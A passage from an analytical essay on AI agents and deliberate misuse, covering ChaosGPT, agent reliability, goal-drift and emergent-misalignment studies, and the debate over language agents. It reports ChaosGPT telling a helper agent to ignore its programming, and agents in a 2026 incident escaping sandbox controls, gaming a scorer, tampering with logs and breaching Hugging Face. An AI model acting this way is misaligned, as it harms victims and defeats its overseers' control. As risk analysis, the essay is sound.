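About a week after Auto-GPT came out, somebody posted a roughly 25-minute YouTube video of a copy of the program running under the name ChaosGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user had given it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Fox News listed its five goals: wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and live for ever. The program ran in continuous mode. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT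 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'* quotes the on-screen warning that this mode was potentially dangerous and might make the AI run for ever or do things its user would not normally authorise.

According to Futurism, ChaosGPT had tools that let it browse the internet, read and write files, run code and exchange messages with other GPT agents. Its output followed a fixed pattern of thoughts, reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan. Its first plan was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results, and work out how to fit the weapons into its long-term planning.

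The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. According to The Decoder, ChaosGPT then generated text reasoning that it would need more power to get such a weapon, and that the best way to gain power was to manipulate people. Although the user had asked for the end of humanity, the plan was to stay within the law. It began with Twitter. One tweet called human beings destructive and selfish and said they had to be eliminated. Another asked what would happen if ChaosGPT got hold of a Tsar Bomba.

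ChaosGPT also started a second agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and asked it to research deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When this didn't work, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reported that the project's only effect was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

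The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* gave two reasons why ChaosGPT failed: it lacked the intelligence to operate dangerous weapons, and it lacked the means. Agents of this kind planned badly over long periods and repeated their own mistakes, so better tools would not have been enough. But a brilliant planner with a search engine and a Twitter account would also have struggled. In the thread *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's user forum, somebody pointed out that most critical systems are behind passwords, which the program had no special ability to get past, and that it would stop when its owner switched off the laptop.

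It is unclear which model ran ChaosGPT's main loop, because accounts differ. Only The Decoder directly names the model, as GPT-3.5. Hendrycks and colleagues imply that it was GPT-4, and Futurism and Fox News both connect Auto-GPT with GPT-4 without saying which model ChaosGPT used. Fox News also attributes Auto-GPT to OpenAI, although it was created by Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, so its details deserve some caution. Auto-GPT could run on either model, since its instructions include an option to use only GPT-3.5. But it could also create GPT-3.5 helpers, as it did in the video, and The Decoder may have mistaken the helper's model for the main one. If the main model was GPT-3.5, the episode is weaker evidence about what GPT-4 could do as an agent.

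It's also doubtful that the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters", as Hendrycks and colleagues claim. None of the news accounts describes such a step. According to Vice, the user typed in the goals and the program complied. The villainous character could perhaps count as a bypass, since it framed the request as a role. The only refusal in the accounts came from the helper, and ChaosGPT failed to get around it. It seems more likely that the main model's safeguards didn't react to the request than that anyone defeated them.

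### An easy wrapper and a useless agent

Episodes like this reassured many people. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that Auto-GPT had made them less worried about GPT-4 and its successors, because it had been out for weeks and not much had come of it. The post had predicted an internet full of bots "thinking" and doing things within a year. The commenter had a good point. A wrapper is easy to write because it hardly does anything. The agent's competence comes from the model, so if the model is incompetent, the agent will be too, whatever its goal. On this view, ChaosGPT showed only that it is easy to build an agent that does not work.

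Early users did get some work done with these programs. Kahn mentions people who used them to look for sales prospects, research products, prepare for podcasts and debug software. But Nathan Benaich, an investor he interviewed, wondered how robust the agents would be across the many unusual tasks people would give them.

Robustness was the problem because even a small error rate compounds over many steps. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, independent of the other steps. Its chance of finishing a 20-step task is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, and for 100 steps it's about 0.6%. Such an agent could look impressive in a short demonstration and still be useless for long tasks. It would have a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps. With an error rate of 1%, that length rises to about 69 steps, and with 0.1%, to about 693. This model is too simple,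 since real agents can notice and correct mistakes, as the rowing club's did, but it shows how modest-looking gains in reliability can make an agent able to finish long tasks without any change to its wrapper.

Measurements since 2023 show gains of this kind. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. Both figures refer to how long the tasks take a skilled person, not how long the agent runs.

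METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its present tasks are long enough, so the latest figure is only a lower bound. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The measurements require success only half the time, which is a low standard for most jobs and may be much too low for a project that one failure would expose. This matters less to an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed. METR also tests each model inside a wrapper, and better wrappers may account for some of the improvement. These problems are far too small to cancel the 270-fold improvement.

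Stein's study bears on the second thing ChaosGPT lacked, the means to act. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Over those 16 months, tools that change something, such as sending an email or editing a file, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. The main cause was the growth of general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Tools for moving money, where the stakes are higher, also grew fast.

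Stein estimated use from download counts, which were available for only about a quarter of the tools, and could not see whether agents called the tools once they were downloaded. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads. The study is therefore good evidence that developers are giving agents much wider powers, but weaker evidence of how much agents use those powers outside programming. A browser tool also doesn't by itself give an agent access to a bank account or a laboratory. The forum user's point about passwords still holds, though an agent that can operate a browser can use any password it has.

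The spread of personal agents such as OpenClaw, whose growth in early 2026 broke records for open-source projects, is consistent with the argument but only limited evidence for it. Auto-GPT also spread very quickly, and its popularity was a poor guide to whether it worked.

The objection was right about 2023, and right that an agent's competence comes mostly from the model, not the wrapper. But that offers little lasting comfort, because each new model improves the agents that people can build with wrappers they already have. The premise that agents are easy to build still stands. The objection instead makes the argument depend more on the premise that capable enough AI will exist, as Bengio already had when he wrote that ChatGPT was not yet smarter than people.

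The evidence is weaker against a narrower version of the objection, that wrapping a model designed from the start to be passive might not produce as good an agent as wrapping one intended for acting. The success of the agents of 2026 doesn't rule this out, because they run on models that their developers intended for acting. Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as focused on building general-purpose agents, and point out that post-training makes a language model more goal-directed than pre-training alone does. GPT-4, which OpenAI had shaped mainly for conversation, performed badly as an agent.

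Bengio would presumably answer that a superhuman oracle could predict what a competent agent would do, even if nobody had trained it to act as one. Bengio and colleagues note that a language model without post-training can act in a goal-directed way if the wrapper puts the goals in the text, because the most likely continuation is what a person with those goals would have written. This is convincing if the oracle is as good at practical matters as it is at chemistry. If it is excellent at theory but poor at predicting how projects go wrong, the wrapper might produce an agent that keeps failing at obstacles like the rejected email address. Nobody has built a superhuman oracle, so nobody has been able to test this yet.

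### Writing, running and training

"Easy to build" can also refer to any of three costs of very different sizes, and people on both sides of the debate tend to cite whichever one supports their case.

Writing the wrapper takes very little effort. Nakajima, the investor who wrote BabyAGI, told Kahn that he was new to GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Yet other developers took up his program at once, partly because its code was simpler than Auto-GPT's. People who cannot write a wrapper can download one or, increasingly, have an AI write its parts. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool packages in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. Amateurs and small developers often build tools before large companies do. An unofficial connection between agents and Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, several months before Anthropic and OpenAI offered their own.

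Running the agent costs more, and the cost grows faster than the length of the job because the basic loop sends the model the whole record at every pass. If each pass adds 1,000 fragments of text, the model will have read about 5 million fragments after 100 passes and about 500 million after 1,000, so ten times as many passes means roughly a hundred times as much reading. Early users of Auto-GPT could run up alarming bills for this reason. Shortening the record avoids much of the reading but risks losing something the agent needs later. For a harmful project, the running cost sets some limit on how many agents one person can operate and for how long. If the model is hosted, the bills also create a record of who is paying.

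Training a leading model costs far more, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Almost nobody who might want to build a destructive agent could pay that, and if everyone had to train their own model, the premise would be false for all but governments and large companies. But the developer pays this cost once, and each person who then builds an agent on the model pays only for the wrapper and for running it. So the premise holds for people who can get access to a capable model that somebody else has trained, or to its weights.

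## Harmful goals from human intent and from misalignment

A wrapper passes on whatever goal somebody types into it. A harmful goal leads to the harm its author wanted only if the agent pursues it throughout a long and complicated job. Agents can also cause harm without being told to, and it is often difficult to tell whether a person intended a particular harm.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio sorted the harms AI might cause by whether its operators intended them and by whose goals conflicted.

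| Category | Examples | Whose aims conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate destructive use | Fraud, cyberattacks, bioweapons | The operator's with society's |
| Unintended harm | Systems that discriminate against women or happen to polarise politics | The AI's with the operator's |
| Loss of control, intended or not | An AI with a strong goal of preserving itself | The AI's with both the operator's and society's |

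He called all of these conflicts misalignment, even the conflict between a criminal and everybody else, where the AI may be working perfectly. He was mainly concerned with deliberate use and loss of control.

Bengio's description of loss of control does not quite fit cases where a person sets an AI loose on purpose. If someone tells an agent to survive at all costs and it copies itself onto thousands of computers, it has done what it was told. Its aims conflict with society's, but not with the user's until the user wants it to stop.

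FAI's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023), a blog post from an American think tank, describes how that might happen. A man whose girlfriend has left him gives an agent her photographs, her worst fears and her food allergies, and tells it to terrorise her, avoid detection and copy itself. Synthetic voices phone her and threaten to kill her dog, and food she is allergic to keeps arriving at her door. Eventually he regrets it, but copies are running all over the world and he can't stop them. The agent never malfunctions, and his deliberate use of it becomes a loss of control because he changes his mind.

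The post also gives a reason to start from cases like this one. Believing that an AI might develop harmful goals by itself requires accepting a good deal of contested theory, whereas a person could "simply ask an obedient AGI" to do harm. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.) The second case does need fewer assumptions, but it still assumes that the AI is obedient.

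### A goal in plain words

Before language models, a programmer usually gave a learning system its goal as a formula that scored results, and the formula often rewarded the wrong thing. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an attempt to teach an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the agent for the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent learned to turn the brick upside down. An agent built on a language model gets its goal as a sentence, such as "put the red brick on the blue one", and the model uses its general knowledge to interpret what the speaker meant.

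This makes a bad goal as easy to state as a good one. Ten years earlier, an attacker would have had to write a scoring formula for his attack and train a system on it, and the system might well have learned to score highly without doing what he wanted.

Someone might still doubt that a sentence is enough to give an AI a harmful goal, if intelligence and goals are linked. In his FAQ, Bengio gave two replies to this objection besides the points about human compassion and the game of Go. First, a user could cause harm without asking for it, by requesting something like military victory and not making the avoidance of harm an overriding condition. Second, the objection assumes that the AI has a basic instruction against harming people, but how to specify such a constraint is an unsolved research problem.

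Bengio also warned that an AI may understand what people want without doing it. He meant this as a problem for well-meaning users, but malicious users face it too.

### Why an attacker needs alignment too

People cannot use an AI to set up a dictatorship, or to carry out any other plan that takes many steps, unless they can get it to act reliably on their aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) concludes that catastrophic misuse seems to depend on an AI that is at least partly aligned with its operators.

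Bengio holds that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI do what people intend, and also that a genocidal person could simply tell one to kill. These claims are in tension, because the genocidal person wouldn't know how to make the AI do what he intends either. Unsolved alignment would then give people some protection from him, which solving alignment would remove.

The two claims are compatible if some purposes need less alignment than others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI shares someone's goals as they are now, from dynamic alignment, in which it keeps up as those goals change. Someone who wants to rule a country needs dynamic alignment, because he will keep giving new orders for as long as he is in power. He also has to be able to believe what the AI tells him. Someone who wants to destroy the country has only one order to give and can manage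 with static alignment.

Someone who wants to use AI for destruction also has less reason to worry that it will misunderstand the order. Human life depends on fairly special conditions, so a powerful AI that misunderstood an order to wreck a country would probably still wreck something, while most misunderstandings of an order to govern the country well would lead to failure.

However, this only makes the destroyer's outcome easy to specify. His agent still has to get the steps right. An agent that misunderstands one stage in growing a virus may end up with only dead cells, and ChaosGPT, which was given about as broad a destructive goal as possible, only posted two tweets. An AI that misunderstands a destructive goal is dangerous mainly if it is powerful enough to cause damage whatever it ends up doing.

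To carry out a harmful order, an agent might gather money and computers and resist attempts to switch it off, and these subgoals could come to replace the original goal. The person who gave the order would then have lost control of the agent, but it would still be dangerous to everyone else. The risk of losing control might deter an attacker who hopes to survive his own attack, but it would not deter one who wants everyone dead, including himself.

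Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also describe a "worst of both worlds", in which partial alignment does little to stop an AI from taking over but is enough to let someone misuse it for one catastrophic act. How worrying this is depends on how well agents keep following an order while alignment remains unsolved. Researchers have begun to measure this.

### How well agents keep an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave the agent a standing instruction to pursue one goal, such as maximising profit. The agent then received news reports and emails from staff and investors that pushed it towards a conflicting goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, though none contained an explicit instruction to switch.

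An agent's drift score was the fall in the share of its budget spent on investments that served the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. An agent that spent 80% of its budget on such investments without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

When the instruction only stated the goal, the agents drifted a lot. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Arike and colleagues then added two sentences, of the kind a fanatic would write anyway, telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the competing consideration. This sharply reduced the drift for every model.

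The same models could therefore pursue either of two opposed goals depending on a few words, which in practice answers the objection that intelligence and goals can't be separated. But the objection was partly right, because the most effective emails suggested that the agent would be more helpful or less harmful if it changed course. Arike and colleagues think this shows the lasting influence of the values that developers train into their models.

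In a harder test, the agent had to follow a temporary goal first and then return to its main one. GPT-4o mini, a small model, drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, returned to its main goal even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens of text. In 240 runs it never drifted in what it bought, though in the hardest runs it was a little slow to sell what it already held. Drift seemed to come mainly from imitation, because after a long record of pursuing profit, a model is likely to continue the pattern.

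Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction, some while apparently recognising the right goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. An attacker who planned to hand a long project from one agent to another would have to worry about later agents inheriting drift from earlier ones.

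Menon and colleagues also reversed the standing instruction partway through a run. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. This resembles static alignment on a small scale, and it suggests a mundane way the regretful boyfriend might lose control of his agent, which could keep imitating its past actions after he rewrites the order.

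The closest thing to a harmful goal in these experiments was prioritizing insured patients over uninsured ones in a simulated emergency department, however ill they were. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying in each round. These deaths and messages from the administration pressured the agent to treat the sickest first, but most of the recent models continued to prioritize insured patients.

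The dying patients were fictional, and some transcripts contained signs that a model had recognised an evaluation. The agents always chose between two clear options. In a real attack, an agent would have to work much longer, and failed attempts might divert it from its goal more than emails do. Yet the newest models in these tests date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

The results weaken the hope that unsolved alignment will hinder attackers. Nobody had solved alignment by 2025, but ordinary commercial agents could already keep a simple goal under pressure. Companies have a strong incentive to improve on this, because customers want agents that stay on task. Menon and colleagues point out that more persistent agents would also bring new risks, since a deceptive agent is currently limited by its inability to stick to its aims for long.

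### Narrow training and broad harm

Someone who has a model's weights can also train a harmful tendency into it, and the result may be worse than they intended. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues showed this effect with examples of insecure code.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.3-70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, before and after further training on risky financial advice. The share of its answers counted as misaligned on an alignment test rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

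This is useful to someone who wants a harmful AI and doesn't much care what kind, but less useful to someone who wants an AI that will reliably help him carry out a particular plan. A model that has become less honest may also be less honest with him, and one that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time does not misbehave the other 60%.

Someone who trains a model to do harm might try to confine the harm to one subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, changed the schedule of one such training run to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well but behave better elsewhere. They found no strong example of this. They also found that some questions brought out much more bad behaviour than others.

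The kind of damage depends on the training material. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice made harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why the bad behaviour spreads, but according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), they have found similar patterns of internal activity in models misaligned by separate training runs, and can change a model's behaviour by altering those patterns. In the Llama experiment, pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced the misaligned share to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the same technique can make a model less honest.

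These findings all concern answers to questions. A model that recommends something harmful in two answers out of five isn't necessarily pursuing a harmful goal, and an attacker who wants a model to pursue a goal consistently would probably do better to give it a firm instruction than to train it on bad financial advice. For the larger argument, emergent misalignment mainly makes intent harder to identify, because a developer who trained a model on careless financial advice by mistake and a saboteur who did so on purpose could end up with the same model.

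### The dispute over language agents

Making AI more obedient might do more harm than good if obedience helps attackers along with everyone else. Philosophers have debated this in a short exchange that began with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023).

They were concerned with what they call a misalignment catastrophe, in which humans lose control of an AGI, and explicitly set aside catastrophes that people use one to cause on purpose. They define a language agent as a language model inside a wrapper that stores the agent's beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Nobody has to turn the goal into a formula, so mistakes like the upside-down brick should not arise. Such an agent should also be less likely to confuse means with ends. Earlier agents that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when few chests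 were left, whereas a language model can work out that spare keys are useless. Because the plans are in plain language, people or other programs can read them and stop a dangerous one.

To show how much language agents could reduce the risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from a 2021 estimate by Joe Carlsmith. He gave a probability of 0.4 that safe AGI will be hard to build, 0.65 that some systems will then seek power, 0.4 that this will leave humanity disempowered, and 0.95 that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Their product is about 10%. If language agents reduce both of the 0.4s tenfold and halve the 0.65, the total falls to about 0.05%. If they only halve the 0.4s and cut the 0.65 by a quarter, it falls to about 1.9%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer these figures as illustrations and say that precise probabilities are hard to assign.

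Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, granted that language agents might make it easier to align AI with human intentions, but argued that this would also make it easier to align AI with harmful ones, so more harmful systems would be built. Armies, repressive governments and criminals all have reasons to want such systems, and people who cannot program would gain the most. Even a false belief that alignment had become easy could tempt people to try building them. Language agents' readable plans might also help attackers. An organisation considering an AI-designed bioweapon but afraid of an accident would be less hesitant if it could check what the system was going to do.

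Yum also made the bolder claim that language agents would probably do more harm than good, though he admitted that his support for it was more speculative. He compared possible benefits, such as better cancer detection, with possible harms, such as bioweapons and mass surveillance. He argued that the harms would be harder to reverse and would spread faster, since criminals don't wait for regulators. He also considered the objection that misaligned AI is dangerous anyway. He replied that its failures are often harmless, as when a program for writing Christmas carols produced nonsense, while an AI that faithfully served a malicious user would almost always be dangerous.

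Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, shared Yum's concern about malicious use and agreed that there might be difficult trade-offs between the two risks. But he thought Yum should have judged the alignment method by comparing a world that adopts it with one that doesn't. Much of Yum's list would happen in both, since progress in computer vision and language models will improve surveillance and cancer detection whether or not anybody solves alignment. The list also left out a misalignment catastrophe, which is the main thing the method is supposed to prevent. The carols don't count as one, because people who worry about misalignment are thinking of advanced agents that competently do something unintended.

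Yum's modest claim, that easier alignment helps malicious people too, survives this reply. His bolder one does not survive as he argued it, although Kirk-Giannini shows only that it lacks support, not that it is false. Bengio's poll can make the remaining disagreement more exact. Its formula counts a malicious order as soon as someone gives it. Suppose that q is the probability that an AI actually pursues such an order if people give one. With PB as the probability of a malicious order and PC as that of a dangerously misaligned AI, the probability that some AI sets out towards a catastrophe is

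1 − (1 − q × PB) × (1 − PC)

If solving alignment raised q to 1 and lowered PC to 0, this would equal PB. The table keeps PB at 0.9 and varies the conditions that hold before anyone solves alignment.

| q before | PC before | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 94.5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 61.5% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 98.1% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 86.7% | 90% |

On these invented numbers, Yum's bolder claim is clearly right only in the one case where AI systems often disobey malicious orders and misaligned systems are not very likely to aim at anything catastrophic. If q is already 0.9, solving alignment can add at most nine percentage points to the risk, and it reduces the risk whenever PC is above about 0.47. The calculation leaves out the help that aligned AI could give defenders, which would further strengthen the case for solving alignment. It also treats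 all catastrophes as equally bad.

The experiments on goal-keeping suggest that, refusals aside, q is already fairly high and will rise for commercial reasons whatever alignment researchers do. This supports Kirk-Giannini's doubts about Yum's conclusion. It doesn't weaken Bengio's original argument, because an attacker wouldn't have to wait for alignment research to succeed.

In Yum's argument, alignment means obedience to whoever gives the orders, which is only one of its meanings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that an AI could instead be aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally. Such an AI would be aligned with potential victims as well as its users, so it should refuse to help a murderer.

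The same methods can also align an AI with a much smaller group. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite constitutional AI, a method in which a language model provides the feedback for training. Its developers acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Training for helpfulness also makes a model more useful to anyone who gets round its training for harmlessness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, even though alignment in principle need not.

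### Who intended what

ChaosGPT's order to destroy humanity may have been a joke, though it looks like a clear case of deliberate destructive use. If it was a joke, a capable agent that tried to kill everybody would have been misaligned, because it would have followed its author's words rather than his intention to put on a show for YouTube. Better alignment with users would prevent that kind of harm, but it would not stop an agent whose user meant the order seriously.

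In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had wanted the agents to hack, but only inside an isolated test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The computer security news site CyberScoop reports that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work" and to collaborate with other agents.

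*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices. It reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly in a separate environment, used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt's summary adds that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

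Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

Nobody ordered the agents to do this, and OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. For several days they acted against the wishes of both their operator and their victim, which fits Bengio's category of loss of control, although they seem to have been pursuing a better score more than their own survival. Yet OpenAI had chosen the hacking task, the reduced safeguards and the training for persistence. If it also had warning signs weeks earlier, as Axios reports, it may have been negligent, a possibility that a simple division between intended and unintended harm leaves out.

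The incident also weakens part of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case. Agents built on language models pursued a high score at the expense of the task, much as the older system did with the Lego brick. One likely reason is that developers now train language models with reinforcement learning, which brings back scoring formulas. The agents wrote their messages in readable language, but that helped investigators more than it helped Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says it plans to monitor the reasoning that models write out more closely, and maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

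The episode might encourage a would-be attacker, since it shows that agents can carry out a break-in lasting several days against a real company. But the agents neglected the job their operator had given them while they did this, and an attacker's agents might neglect his job too.

A case from February 2026 is harder to classify. An agent published an attack on one of the people who maintain an open-source project. Its operator had given it only loose instructions. If those instructions neither asked for such an attack nor ruled it out, the agent did not clearly disobey, and the operator did not clearly intend the harm. Bengio's category of unintended harm comes closest, but he describes it as a conflict between the AI and its operator, and there is little conflict if the operator had no definite wishes.

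More obedience would not have helped much here, because the operator gave so few instructions. The operator would have had to say more, or the model would have needed decent standards of its own for situations the instructions didn't cover. Someone who did want the attack could also leave the instructions vague on purpose, with a fairly good idea of where they would lead, and truthfully say afterwards that he had never asked for it.

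## People who would give an AI a harmful goal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that someone would unleash a dangerous AI, and they group together psychopaths, workers who have lost their livelihoods, people attached to a chatbot and eminent AI scientists. These people would give an AI very different goals, and only some of them want anyone to die.

| Group | What they might tell an agent to do | How it could end in catastrophe |
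|---|---|---|
| People who want mass death | Kill as many people as possible | The agent succeeds |
| People who want limited harm | Rob this bank, cripple that army | The harm spreads, or many attacks add up |
| People who welcome AI replacing humanity | Grow, and answer to nobody | The AI displaces people, as they hoped |
| People who would free an AI for its own sake | Look after yourself | The AI's interests conflict with those of people |
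| Reckless people and jokers | Almost anything | The agent is capable and follows the order |

In Bengio's poll, people who want mass death and people who joke about it count towards statement B, which is about a catastrophic order. People who would free an AI or make it humanity's successor count mostly towards statement C, which is about a dangerously misaligned AI.

Most people who would use an agent for harm probably want limited harm, since fraud and theft are far more common than attempts at mass murder. Fraud depends on the continued existence of banks and victims. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, makes a similar point about most terrorists and states. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and North Korea's leaders would find it harder to control territory after a nuclear winter had ruined the harvests. An agent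 given a limited goal can still do unlimited damage if it pursues that goal badly. Bengio imagines a military AI that is built to destroy an enemy's computer systems and comes to treat the enemy's people as an obstacle.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about "accelerationism", the view that AI should develop as fast as possible without restrictions, which they call alarmingly common among leading researchers and executives. But someone can want fast progress because they expect people to benefit from it. Hendrycks and colleagues also quote the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thinks that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" in the long run and that this is okay. Expecting and accepting that outcome doesn't imply wanting to bring it about. The few who would give an AI a harmful goal deserve attention because they could have expertise, money and a job that gives them access to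 the most capable systems, all of which a lone murderer usually lacks.

People who give an AI a harmful goal as a joke act quickly, as whoever set up ChaosGPT did, but presumably fewer would do it with an agent that might succeed. The jokes of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how many people would give a capable agent the same goal.

### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people this premise depends on, those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He argued that people and their circumstances vary so much that, for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people will choose it. Their reasons might be ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusions, or curiosity about what would happen.

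Bostrom illustrated this with an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. One person still couldn't devastate civilisation, because it would be very hard to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But he thought it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. Many of them might not want to end civilisation, but their combined attacks would end it.

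He then supposed that the weapon was harder to build and took five semi-skilled people a year. If they built one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but a germ that could kill billions from a single release would probably end civilisation within a few years. A technology can therefore be catastrophic because it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. AI agents could do either, depending on what they are good at.

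Bostrom called the existence of the apocalyptic residual a plausible assumption, but did not count its members. Sceptics about the wider danger also accept that such people exist. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. Yet they consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. They doubt that these people have the means to do it.

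The small fraction of people who would choose mass destruction matters only when many people have the means. Bostrom points out that if one in a million of those who could launch a nuclear first strike would do so, the chance of finding such a person among ten would be about 1 in 100,000, which is little cause for alarm. When only a few people have that power, the danger comes from ordinary incentives, such as the fear that a rival will strike first.

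### Who would press the button

According to *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026), a review of this literature, two 2018 papers by Torres define an apocalyptic agent as anyone who would press a button that instantly killed all humans. The papers list four human types and two hypothetical ones: hostile extraterrestrials and a superintelligence with the wrong values.

| Type | Reason for pressing the button | Example |
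|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic terrorists | To hasten a prophesied end | James Ellison, an American militia leader who thought a race war would bring the Second Coming |
| Misguided moral actors | To end suffering | Negative utilitarians, for whom only the prevention of suffering matters |
| Radical ecoterrorists | To save the rest of nature | The Gaia Liberation Front, which favours a pandemic that only affects humans |
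| Idiosyncratic actors | Personal grievances or a private mixture of beliefs | Eric Harris, one of the Columbine school killers, who wrote that he wanted to kill mankind |

Some of these examples fit the definition badly. In an earlier version of the typology, *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) argued that a person who sets out to cause extinction must not value their own survival and must want everyone else dead too. Ellison wanted a war that would bring Christ back, not the death of everyone. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) deals with this by separating such people's aims from their motives, so that people with the same motive can have different aims. The four possible aims are to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to trigger global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause extinction.

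Even people who want mass death may need an obedient AI. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. To use AI for this, its members would have needed a system they could trust to spare the right people, leave the planet habitable, and stop. A negative utilitarian would want reliability for a different reason, because an attack that only half worked would increase suffering. Torres expects such a person to prefer a weapon that is very likely to kill everybody, so an unreliable AI would not suit them.

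The button is a poor test of intention because pressing it takes no money, planning or courage, and the person who presses it never has to face a victim. Many people who would press it in a moment of despair would not spend two years working toward the same result. But Bengio fears that AI will make destruction more like pressing a button. If he is right, the test will become more relevant as AI improves.

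### Aum Shinrikyo

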